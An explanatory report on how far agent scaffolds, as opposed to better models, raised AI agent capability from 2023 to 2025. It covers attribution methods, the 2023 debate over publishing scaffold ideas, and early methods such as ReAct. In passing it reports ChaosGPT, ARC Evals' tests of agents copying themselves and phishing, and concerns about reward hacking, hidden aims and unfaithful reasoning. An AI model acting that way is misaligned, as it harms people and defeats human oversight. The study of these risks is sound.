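# How much agent scaffolding improved AI capability compared with better models, 2023 to 2025

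## What a scaffold is and how to separate its effect from the model's

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside another program, called a scaffold or, by many authors, a harness. The scaffold gives the model tools, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and calls the model repeatedly until the task ends. Between 2023 and 2025, agents became much better at work that takes many steps, such as repairing software. Models and scaffolds both improved, often at the same time, so a higher score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study that varies models and scaffolds independently, notes that researchers routinely report gains from scaffolds but seldom ask directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

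How much scaffolds helped matters to a 2023 dispute, in which some people worried about AI risk argued that ideas for better scaffolds should not be discussed publicly. Withholding those ideas could have slowed agents' progress only if scaffolds contributed a good deal to it.

### Pretraining, post-training and scaffolding

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect, so that it gets better at predicting the text that comes next. The result is a pretrained or "base" model, which has absorbed a lot of information but only continues text. If a user asks it to fix a bug, it may well write a second bug report instead.

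Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Post-training usually needs much less computing power than pretraining, but it also changes the weights. An agent's underlying model is the network after both stages, so a "better model" may owe its advantage to either of them. The distinction has become more important because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from larger models alone.

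A scaffold is software that runs around a model without changing its weights. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, write that it typically manages access to a command line or search engine, the choice of which text the model receives, storage of notes, standing instructions, calls to other models, and procedures that sample several answers and pick one. Post-training does change the weights, but it can produce some of the same behaviour. For example, step-by-step reasoning is a result of scaffolding if a prompt asks for it, and of post-training if developers have trained the model to do it without being asked.

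Tool use also depends on both the scaffold and the model. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as to run a command or open a file, and a program carries it out. The program is part of the scaffold, but the model's skill in making sensible requests may come from training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* treats tool use, prompting and scaffolding as separate categories, and rates each technique by how much more pretraining compute would produce the same improvement. The broader definition, in which the scaffold includes prompts and tools as long as nobody retrains the model, suits this report's question better.

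### One bug, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in the documentation of its toolkit for building agents. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts.

| Step | What the model does | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing yet | Puts together the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request, and sends them to the model |
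| First tool call | Outputs a request to run the tests | Runs them and adds the output, three failures, to the conversation |
| Second tool call | Outputs requests to read auth.ts and its test file | Adds the contents of both files |
| Repair | Outputs an edit to auth.ts and a request to run the tests again | Changes the file, runs the tests and adds the result: all three pass |
| Submission | Outputs a closing message that contains no tool request | Ends the loop and returns the result to the user |

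The model supplies the diagnosis and the repair, but it never accesses the file directly. The scaffold carries out every action on the computer by executing parts of the model's output. The model also keeps no memory between steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent appends each tool result to the earlier prompt and sends the model the whole, longer text again. GitHub's documentation for its own coding agent calls the program's part in this "purely mechanical", since the model's output determines when the loop stops.

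Such a loop can be very short. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch* (Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues) presents one of about 60 lines, which ends the run when the model outputs the word "exit". It reports that an agent of this design can score up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by human reviewers. The related program mini-SWE-agent has a main component of under 100 lines. Its only tool is bash, the ordinary command line (SWE-bench, 2025).

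The scaffold itself can affect how well a model performs. Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can process in one call. When a long session nears that limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces the older history with a summary, which may omit early instructions. Programmers can also cap the number of turns. With a cap of two, the run in the table would have stopped before the edit, and the model would have failed to fix the bug.

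*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) formalizes this division of labour by defining a harness *h* as three procedures: one builds the context the model receives, another executes the model's action and updates the record, and the last decides whether to stop. An agent is then the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness, and a benchmark score is a property of the pair.

The division of work between the harness and the model varies considerably. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a range. At one extreme, the harness performs every step on which success depends and the model fills in templates, which raises average scores and makes different models look alike. At the other, the model does everything, including writing the final records, so a weak model may fail because of clerical errors even when its decisions were right.

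### Changing one part at a time

A fixed-scaffold comparison runs different models in the same scaffold, so that differences in score come from the models. The SWE-bench team maintains such a ranking by running every model in mini-SWE-agent, and says it does not tune the setup to raise scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in this scaffold and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%.

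Keeping a scaffold constant while changing the model is difficult. Even results from the first and second major releases of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, according to SWE-bench, because the second takes actions through the models' tool-calling interface, while the first extracted them from plain text. Bolin mentions that OpenAI's agent ships with separate instructions for particular models, so switching the model also changes part of the prompt.

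In a fixed-model comparison, the model stays the same while the scaffold changes. The same survey gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o ranging from 23.2% with the scaffold SWE-agent to 38.8% with Agentless, but these figures come from different sources, and other conditions may have differed too. Wang and colleagues use stricter controls, keeping the tasks, model files, software that serves the model, context window, time limit and set of random seeds the same when they swap harnesses. They count a harness's own prompts and retry rules as part of what they are testing.

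When both the model and the scaffold changed, neither comparison alone can show how much each contributed to the gain. That requires testing every model with every scaffold. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Invented scores | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 50% | 55% |

Suppose that a laboratory moves from the old model in the simple scaffold to the new model in the elaborate one, and its score rises by 45 points, from 10% to 55%. If we change the model first, the score goes to 50% and then to 55%, which credits 40 points to the model and 5 to the scaffold. If we change the scaffold first, the score goes to 20% and then to 55%, which credits 10 points to the scaffold and 35 to the model. Both splits are arithmetically correct, and they differ because the elaborate scaffold adds 10 points to the old model but only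 5 to the new one. Statisticians call this an interaction. Averaging the two orders gives 37.5 points for the model and 7.5 for the scaffold, but the average is a convention, and it hides the drop in the scaffold's effect from 10 points to 5.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two designs as valid for comparing models. One locks a single disclosed harness for all of them, and the resulting ranking holds only under that harness. The other is a full grid like the one above. With a grid and repeated runs, Wang and colleagues write each score as a sum:

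score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

They then report each term's share of the total variation. This differs from its share of the improvement because variation adds up squared distances from the mean, which exaggerates the larger effect. In the invented grid, the model's average effect is five times the scaffold's, but the model accounts for about 96% of the variation and the scaffold for about 4%.

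The shares also depend on which models and scaffolds are in the grid. If we replace the old model with a close rival of the new one, scoring 52% in the simple scaffold and 57% in the elaborate one, the scaffold has the larger effect, 5 points against 2, even though the scaffold hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues argue that harnesses often matter more than models, but they limit the claim to long tasks and leading models of comparable ability. Even if they are right, better models could still have driven most of the progress from 2023 to 2025, because a comparison across those years is between weak models and much stronger ones.

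### The same effects in log-odds

A gain of one percentage point also means different things depending on the starting score. Going from 98% to 99% halves the failures and going from 1% to 2% doubles the successes, but going from 50% to 51% changes little. A model at 95% cannot gain 10 points however good its new scaffold is. Gundlach and colleagues therefore convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. The steps from 1% to 2% and from 98% to 99% are each worth about 0.70 on this scale, and the step from 50% to 51% is worth about 0.04.

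| Change in the invented example | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| New model, in the simple scaffold | 40 | 2.20 |
| New model, in the elaborate scaffold | 35 | 1.59 |
| Elaborate scaffold, with the old model | 10 | 0.81 |
| Elaborate scaffold, with the new model | 5 | 0.20 |

The total gain is now 2.40 in log-odds, and the order of the changes matters more than before. The scaffold gets 8% of the gain if the model changes first and 34% if the scaffold does, compared with 11% and 22% when the gain is measured in percentage points. Log-odds therefore don't remove the interaction, but they help distinguish a real loss of usefulness from crowding near the top of the scale. With the old model, the elaborate scaffold raised the odds of success from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. The same factor would have raised the new model from 50% to 69%. It reached only 55%, so the scaffold helps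 the new model less on either scale.

The conversion is undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Near those extremes, a single lucky success on a benchmark of a hundred tasks can change the result a lot.

### Four confounds

Even a complete grid can mislead if something besides the model and the scaffold differs between its cells.

Unequal inference budgets are the most common problem. An elaborate scaffold may call the model many more times than a simple one, and Epoch AI found that some of the techniques in its survey raised the cost of running a model by up to about 100 times, so gains that seem to come from better design may come partly from extra spending. The problem also appears in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, which attributes the 2 to 4 point lead of companies' self-reported scores over open-source scaffolds to "prompt design, candidate selection, and compute scaling."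 Compute scaling means spending more on inference, and selecting among several candidates also requires extra spending.

Programmers may also tune a scaffold to the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues caution that the specialist scaffolds in their data might be overfitted to their own tests and generalise poorly. If so, the measured gain would overstate how much the scaffold helps with other work.

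Benchmark answers can turn up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Contamination is usually more likely in newer models, and it makes their lead over older ones look larger than the difference in ability.

Finally, a developer may train a model inside the scaffold later used to test it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, where they observed exceptionally high scores. They call it speculation and say their data cannot demonstrate it. If it does happen, the gain measured by changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed will depend on that model's weights, and another model may not show the same gain in the same scaffold.

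## The 2023 argument over discussing agent scaffolding in public

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and within weeks programmers had built scaffolds that let it pursue a goal without a person writing every prompt. The two best known were Auto-GPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, and BabyAGI, by a venture capitalist who had GPT-4 write the code. Auto-GPT soon rose to number one on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

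A user gave either program a goal in plain English. According to Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), the program then prompted the model to break the goal into subtasks, work on them (sometimes using other software, such as a web search), and judge whether the results were good enough. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the scaffold saved text from earlier steps in files, searched them for passages similar to the current step, and pasted those into the next prompt. By this description, the programmer had decided more of the procedure in advance than in the auth.ts example, where the model chose each action based on a growing record of the session.

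These agents didn't accomplish much. Auto-GPT could search the web, reason modestly about where to look next, and write text, including code with bugs, according to Herd's follow-up, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). It also got stuck in loops and lost track of its goal. Some users found it helpful for market research, but most of the favourable reports in April were about tasks that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could do with a person typing the prompts. Someone gave a copy of Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called it ChaosGPT. It was too weak to get far, but Herd wrote that reading its plans gave him his first visceral fear of AI.

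The origin of Auto-GPT gave people who worried about AI risk a reason to be careful about what they published. Before GPT-4's release, ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had examined whether an agent built from GPT-4 could act on its own. OpenAI described the tests in GPT-4's system card, a public safety document. *Managing risks of our own work*, which ARC Evals published in August 2023, disclosed that Richards, Auto-GPT's creator, had told the group this description inspired him. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, since the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had started independently and before ARC Evals published anything.

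### The case for discretion

Much of the argument took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss AI risk. Many users feared that a powerful AI system might escape human control. An idea that made agents more capable would leave less time to prevent this, so some users treated such ideas as infohazards, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads.

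Herd wrote on 18 April 2023 that he and probably many others had limited their discussion of scaffolds for this reason. He had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, and he compared a bare language model to a person with excellent language who could not pursue goals, monitor progress or remember events. A scaffold could supply those abilities. In his first post he thought it very likely that scaffolds would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the model. He admitted that existing scaffolds were limited and error-prone, but programmers had built them in days, which suggested to him that improving them would be easy too.

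Herd also expected the parts of a scaffold to make each other more useful. If an agent failed to order a hairbrush online, for example, a checking step could find the point of failure, and a memory search could retrieve an earlier order from a similar website. Improving a scaffold takes little computing power, unlike training a leading model, so individuals and small businesses could contribute. He predicted an internet full of such bots within a year. But he conceded in the follow-up that calls to the best models would remain slow and costly, and that continued development of large models might eclipse the whole approach.

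By then Herd had stopped keeping quiet about the idea. Other people were already working on it, and he found that by not discussing it he had failed to think through its consequences for safety. He later commented that it had been unreasonable to hope that nobody would soon think of something so obvious.

In June 2023, Stephen Fowler worried about who would improve agent scaffolds. OpenAI kept the details of its leading models secret, but scaffold developers mostly worked in public, and anyone who knew English could start adjusting the prompts. If a scaffold ever produced general intelligence, Fowler expected it to be the latest of many versions by many programmers. Those programmers would tend to copy versions that did impressive things or made money, and an agent that is very good at making money on command may pursue that goal in harmful ways. More speculatively, he worried that this process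 could favour agents that manipulate people into copying them or that spread without human help, because the versions that survive are the ones that get copied, whatever programmers believe they are selecting for.

Fowler's argument assumed that scaffolds were a plausible route to general intelligence. When a commenter questioned this, he gave a 5–25% chance that better scaffolding would produce general intelligence, or at least a system able to improve itself until it got there. He reasoned that even a recent agent such as Voyager, which played Minecraft, had few components, so developers had many designs left to try. The commenter replied that scaffolding could go a long way towards general intelligence, but that it would be very surprising if GPT-4 were a strong enough core model. Someone else then predicted, with more than 50% confidence, that GPT-4 in the right scaffold would reach roughly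 human-level general intelligence. That claim is much stronger than Fowler's because it concerns a model that already existed. If it were true, the scaffold would have been the only missing part, so keeping scaffolds secret would have mattered a great deal.

People who shared the worry disagreed about how much silence could achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of Auto-GPT, one participant guessed that staying quiet might have delayed such agents by a month or two. Another thought it conceited to believe that anything said on the forum could predictably steer developers. The firmest advice was not to suggest improvements publicly, and above all not to submit code to Auto-GPT or related projects. The person who gave it saw little harm in discussing uses of the program, and thought that slowing the next generation of models mattered more than slowing scaffolds. A few developers had written Auto-GPT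 as a side project, whereas training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the code was not the bottleneck. Someone objected that an easy first version doesn't show that more effort would achieve nothing, since developers could, for instance, train a model specifically for use in Auto-GPT.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a broader appeal in *Request* (2023), asking people who were deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities to stop. He thought that building general AI before anyone understood how it worked would kill everyone. He did not mention scaffolds. In the comments, he explained that the request wasn't aimed at people whose safety research sometimes advanced capabilities as a side effect. A commenter who had raised ARC Evals as a test case thought that its influence on Auto-GPT had probably made no more than a few weeks'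 difference and that its evaluations did a lot of good.

Another commenter on Soares's post advised a job-seeker to work on applications of existing AI and stay away from the frontier. Whether building scaffolds counts as application work depends on how much they add to a model, since a scaffold that adds as much as a new generation of models would advance the frontier.

### Christiano's case for openness

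Some people who expected agents to become dangerous wanted developers to build them early. A writer on LessWrong argued in April 2023 that people would certainly turn language models into agents, so they should do it while the models were weak. Agents would then become more capable gradually, and society would have chances to notice and correct problems. If developers waited, someone might put a scaffold around a far stronger model, and a capable agent would appear suddenly.

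Paul Christiano, who ran ARC Evals' parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, developed this argument and several others in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* on 31 July 2023. He wanted researchers to share the tasks they used to test agents, the results, and the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He was also willing to share design details that slightly improved on the best existing agents if these were hard to separate from the results. But he did not want safety researchers to deliberately speed up agent development. He expected commercial researchers to look for the same improvements anyway, and he was unsure whether better agent design was good on balance.

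Christiano's uncertainty came partly from what he called an overhang, which is capability that existing models could show at small extra cost but don't yet, because few people have worked on drawing it out. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot to performance, a modest later investment could produce a sudden jump. Work on agents in 2023 would leave fewer easy improvements for later. Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, they would slow it by half a day later, and he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable for that slowdown.

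On that guess, society still loses half a day overall. The trade can reduce risk only if time is worth more later, when AI systems are more powerful and people take the danger more seriously. Let *c* be the number of days regained later for each day lost now, and let *v* be the value of a later day compared with a present one. The trade is worthwhile if

*c* × *v* > 1

With Christiano's *c* of 0.5, the trade is worthwhile only if a later day is worth more than twice a present one. He guessed that for technical safety research a later day was worth about twice as much, and in many cases much more, which meets or exceeds that threshold. For policy, he expected the value of a day to double several times, because governments respond to what AI systems can visibly do. The threshold would fall to about 1.1 times if *c* were 0.9, but the trade could never be worthwhile if *c* were 0.

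The value of *c* depends on how neglected scaffolds were. Christiano pointed out that *c* must average zero over all the drivers of AI progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings the future a day closer. It is positive where investment is low and can easily expand later, and negative where investment is already high. He thought it was well below zero for computing hardware and above zero for software. The argument therefore does not justify accelerating AI in general, and it fails for scaffolds if companies were already investing heavily in them.

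Several readers doubted the argument. One replied that work on agents in 2023 would also teach developers how to build them, so they could exploit a stronger model faster when it arrived. Christiano had already heard the related claim that early acceleration leads to more acceleration. He thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite, though he didn't consider the question simple. Another reader pointed out that the trade assumes the next jump in capability won't itself be catastrophic, since regaining time later wouldn't help if a catastrophe had already happened.

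The possibility that GPT-4 needed only the right scaffold to transform the world made Christiano more confident that scaffolding should be discussed openly. If so, he wanted people to find out, get useful work from existing, fairly safe models, and slow the development of stronger ones. People who agreed that GPT-4 had a great deal of unused ability could therefore still disagree about whether to discuss in public how to draw it out.

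Christiano also argued that agents built from readable steps were safer than equally capable systems that relied more on a larger model. Auto-GPT chose individual steps that a person would rate highly, given the goal, and even the models of 2023 would avoid a plan that people found unacceptable. Developers did not have to turn the goal into a measurable score, which made reward hacking less likely, where a model learns to raise its score without doing what its developers intended. A better scaffold would also let developers reach the same ability with a weaker model, which Christiano thought would be less likely to hide other aims by behaving well in training. People could also read what passed between the steps and intervene.

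Fowler had questioned the last of these advantages in June. He argued that text may look clear to a person but mean something different to the model, even when nothing has pushed the model to hide anything. A reader of Christiano's post raised a similar doubt about reward hacking, suggesting that if one model proposes actions and another approves them, the first may find ways to win approval for bad actions.

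Christiano's main argument, which didn't depend on agents, was that people who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions. For example, they might guard a model poorly against theft or trust a test that the model can recognise as a test. He thought better public understanding might therefore cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He gave no calculation for the ratio and said that the benefits were hard to quantify. But he expected them to outweigh the harm because people who build language models already have a good sense of the models' abilities, so publication mostly informs outsiders, including policymakers.

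Christiano also doubted that secrecy could keep the ideas from spreading. People independently came up with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. He thought it did not spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it did not yet work very well. Developers had likewise invented programs like LangChain and Auto-GPT several times, and these became popular before they were very useful. He expected detailed engineering for particular products to matter more in the end than such general ideas, and attributed recent progress in language models mainly to scale and efficiency.

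One commenter on the post pointed out that independent invention does not settle every case. Testing something like ChaosGPT in a controlled setting is fairly easy to justify if people will build it soon anyway. It is harder to justify building a better version that nobody else would have tried, or building it much sooner, and researchers often can't tell in advance which situation they are in. Another commenter worried that secrecy could harm safety research. Some people concerned about AI risk had seen agents like Auto-GPT coming, but the programs had surprised many others, and infohazard policies might leave safety researchers unprepared again while developers talked freely among themselves.

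### Readable steps or end-to-end training

Oliver Habryka, who helped run LessWrong, agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good, but he rejected Christiano's claim that better agents would improve safety. In the comments on Christiano's post, he argued that dividing a task into readable parts improved performance on almost nothing, and that Auto-GPT "does not actually work". He thought the fastest way to better agents was to train models end to end in complex environments such as games, rewarding them for the outcome of the whole task. A model trained this way would learn to plan internally, in ways that people could not easily inspect, and Habryka considered this one of the least safe ways to build agents.

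Christiano replied that language models already came closest to doing useful work through readable methods. They reasoned better when they wrote out one sentence after another, as a person would, and they used tools that people had designed. He conceded that more complex agents added only a little, but expected from the trend that they would become important soon. He was willing to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers with written reasoning would grow, and that the further gain from tools would grow too. He thought end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers used to turn pretrained models into helpful assistants.

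Habryka and Christiano were partly talking about different methods. Habryka separated good prompting, which includes asking for written reasoning, from what he called factored cognition, in which one process hands a subproblem to another and receives the result. He knew of no natural task on which factored cognition beat good prompting. To him, OpenAI's programming model Codex seemed to produce a solution in one go, without imitating human steps. Christiano counted written reasoning and tool use as evidence for his view, so his view could look strong even if elaborate scaffolds like Auto-GPT achieved nothing.

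Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample, because tests that removed parts of its scaffold had shown that those parts mattered. The commenter agreed that an agent trained end to end could do better, but said that such training was expensive and that for many tasks someone would build a passable scaffold first. Habryka accepted the example but wondered whether scaffolds looked important mainly because the people building them couldn't train the models. He guessed that OpenAI would tackle the same problem with a lot of reinforcement learning and perhaps a simple scaffold, which would "not really be that important" to the result.

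Reinforcement learning improves the model itself, so if Habryka's guess was right, people outside the leading companies could have kept all their scaffold ideas secret without slowing those companies much. He would also have been right to doubt that public work on scaffolds would lead to safer agents, since developers would abandon the readable designs once they could train something better.

Christiano then gave a 50% chance that handing subproblems to separate processes, each of which sees only part of the context, would clearly improve performance by about as much as chain of thought. He thought that models trained end to end would continue to reason in steps that at least looked comprehensible, divide tasks into pieces a person could follow, and use tools through interfaces made for people. Habryka predicted that models would do more of their reasoning internally, so their written reasoning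 would become a less faithful account of it. Christiano expected the same for questions of any fixed difficulty, because stronger models can answer the same questions without writing anything down. He still thought that written reasoning would help more and more on the hardest questions.

### ARC Evals' redactions and Open Philanthropy's survey

ARC Evals had to decide what to publish while this argument was going on. In early August 2023 it released its first public report on agents, which it summarised in *ARC Evals new report*. The group had built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and tested them on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In a phishing exercise, one drafted an email and a fake login page to steal a volunteer's password but made serious errors. The group thought it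 unlikely that casual users could build dangerous agents from these models, but cautioned that its agents did not show everything the models could do.

ARC Evals withheld full transcripts of the runs and more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. It also reported how many agents completed each task but not which ones, making models harder to compare. The group explained its decision on 18 August. Its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk, do little to advance dangerous capabilities, and have the support of most people with a stake in the matter. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public debate, so the group chose caution for the time being. Safety researchers could ask for the unpublished material, and the group planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers.

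ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* repeats the concern that publishing full details of its methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. The redactions did not stop people from trying the tasks. One reader of the August report had ChatGPT write a program to count the dogs in an image, a task most of the group's agents had failed, by giving it only the error messages from each attempt. He also used a public browser agent to find the email addresses of two recent recruits at a company, and concluded that a moderately technical person could piece together solutions to nearly all of the tasks. ARC Evals answered that it had run each agent only once and allowed no human help, and that completing pieces of a task is different from completing it alone. The reader's trial shows that someone could get further with public tools than the group's agents had, without seeing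 the group's transcripts. But it was informal and relied on a person to pass on the errors, so it doesn't show that the agents could have finished unaided.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, faced a similar decision when it wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. The officer in charge expected this to bring powerful AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. To avoid acting against the judgement of her peers, she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing AI risk. Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn.

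Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of 47 would still have been in favour. A more serious limitation is that the officer chose whom to survey. She also had influence over funding in their field, and the survey was not anonymous, so some may have hesitated to object. She disclosed that she was married to Christiano and made ARC Evals ineligible for the grants. The respondents were judging whether to fund measurement, and they might have answered differently about publishing a better scaffold.

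Some disagreement remained in the individual answers. Soares had no idea whether the programme would help, because he feared that tests would give false reassurance and doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to bad results. Habryka leaned positive, but his view depended on how much training the grants would pay for. He opposed spending $5 million to train leading models in many game environments and was more comfortable with training runs costing less than $1 million. This concern was consistent with what he had told Christiano about how agents would improve.

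### Claims that later evidence can test

The people who favoured discretion, or whose forecasts gave a reason for it, made these claims:

1. Scaffolds will dramatically increase the effective intelligence of the models inside them (Herd).
2. By about April 2024, the internet will be full of agents that plan and act on their own (Herd).
3. GPT-4 in the right scaffold is enough for roughly human-level general intelligence (an anonymous commenter, with more than 50% confidence). Fowler's related forecast, a 5–25% chance that better scaffolding leads to general intelligence, did not specify the model.
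4. Individuals and small businesses will contribute substantially to the progress of agents, because scaffolds are cheap to improve (Herd and Fowler).
5. Reticence among people worried about AI risk can delay agents by a month or two (a participant in the LessWrong discussion).

Christiano's case for openness included these:

6. Developers will find the general ideas behind scaffolds independently, and engineering for particular products will usually matter more than those ideas.
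7. Work on agents now will use up easy improvements, so that each day of acceleration slows later progress by about half a day.
8. The advantage of written reasoning, tools and divided tasks over immediate answers will grow, with a 50% chance that dividing tasks among separate processes helps about as much as chain of thought.
9. End-to-end training will improve agents only marginally, and models trained in this way will still work in steps that people can at least superficially follow.

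Habryka supported sharing information about capabilities but disagreed with Christiano about how agents would develop:

10. End-to-end training will greatly improve agents, and a company that can train its own models will need only a simple scaffold.
11. Models will do more of their reasoning internally, and their written reasoning will become a less faithful record of it.

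## The scaffolding methods of 2022 and 2023 and the gains their authors reported

Researchers had published several of the basic scaffolding methods before the argument over Auto-GPT began. Chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and ReAct date from 2022, and Reflexion dates from March 2023. Tree of Thoughts, Voyager and Language Agent Tree Search followed later in 2023. Their developers mostly compared the same model with and without the method, and some of the gains were very large. The scores are out of date because later models are far stronger, but the gains still bear on Herd's claim that scaffolds would dramatically increase a model's effective intelligence. How well they support it depends on the baseline, the number of attempts, and whether the model received outside feedback when it was wrong.

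### Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency

Chain-of-thought prompting is about as small as a scaffold can be, because it changes only the prompt. The user includes a few worked examples, each with the reasoning written out before the answer, and the model continues in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model outputs 27 when the examples in the prompt contain only answers, but after worked examples it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

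Their best-known result used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (weights), on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Eight worked examples raised PaLM's score from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model trained to check its answers.

Wei and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought helped only because writing more text before the answer gives a model more computation. They had another Google model, LaMDA, output a row of dots before each answer. It scored 6.4% this way, against 6.5% with ordinary prompting and 14.3% with a chain of thought. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either (6.1%), so the model apparently had to write the steps first and then use them.

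The method worked only in large models, and the PaLM results form a real example of the grid described earlier:

| GSM8K score | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |

If we change the model first, the larger model adds 13 points and the prompt adds 39. If we change the prompt first, it lowers the score by 0.8 points, and the larger model then adds 52.8. Using log-odds doesn't remove this interaction, because the prompt multiplies the large model's odds of success by about six and slightly lowers the small model's. Most of the improvement therefore needed both the prompt and the larger model. The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The method also didn't help with problems that were already easy. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with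 either prompt.

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question, with some randomness, and returns the most common final answer. This works if wrong chains tend to reach different answers while correct ones agree. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question.

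The vote needs no information about which answer is right, but it does need 40 attempts, which take much more inference compute. It also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, because 40 essays would all differ and none would have a majority. Weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the solution made almost no difference (74.1%), because those probabilities were about the same for right and wrong solutions.

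### ReAct: reasoning between actions

A chain of thought can only use what the model already knows. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds actions. The model writes a thought, such as which fact it needs next, and then an action, such as a search. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes its next thought. This is the same loop as in the auth.ts example, except that the worked examples in the prompt also show the model how to reason between actions.

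The most informative baseline for ReAct was a version that acted without writing thoughts, prompted with the same worked examples minus their reasoning. Yao, Zhao and colleagues tested both with PaLM on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as finding a mug and examining it under a lamp. With the best of six prompts for each, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games and the version without thoughts completed 45%. ReAct's average over all six prompts was lower, at 57%, but it won each of the six paired comparisons. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that fits a request, written thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

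The results were weaker on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, scored 27.4%, while chain of thought scored 29.4% from memory. ReAct scored higher on Fever, which asks whether a claim is true, by 60.9% to 56.3%. The team read 200 HotpotQA transcripts and found that invented facts caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, including loops in which it repeated the same thoughts and actions, as Auto-GPT later did. Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of its failures. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from a hybrid that tried ReAct first and, if ReAct ran out of steps, used a vote among chains of thought.

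In another experiment in the paper, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA with the two smaller versions of PaLM, because the models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After the team trained these models on 3,000 transcripts in which ReAct had reached the right answer, ReAct became the best of the four. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one, so a little training on how to use the loop improved results more than a roughly eightfold increase in size.

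That result only partly fits Habryka's expectation that training would matter more than the design of the scaffold, because the models learned to imitate readable steps that people had designed, and the training data came from the scaffold. Publishing a scaffold could therefore help developers train better models. A comparison that treats scaffolding and training as rivals would miss this effect.

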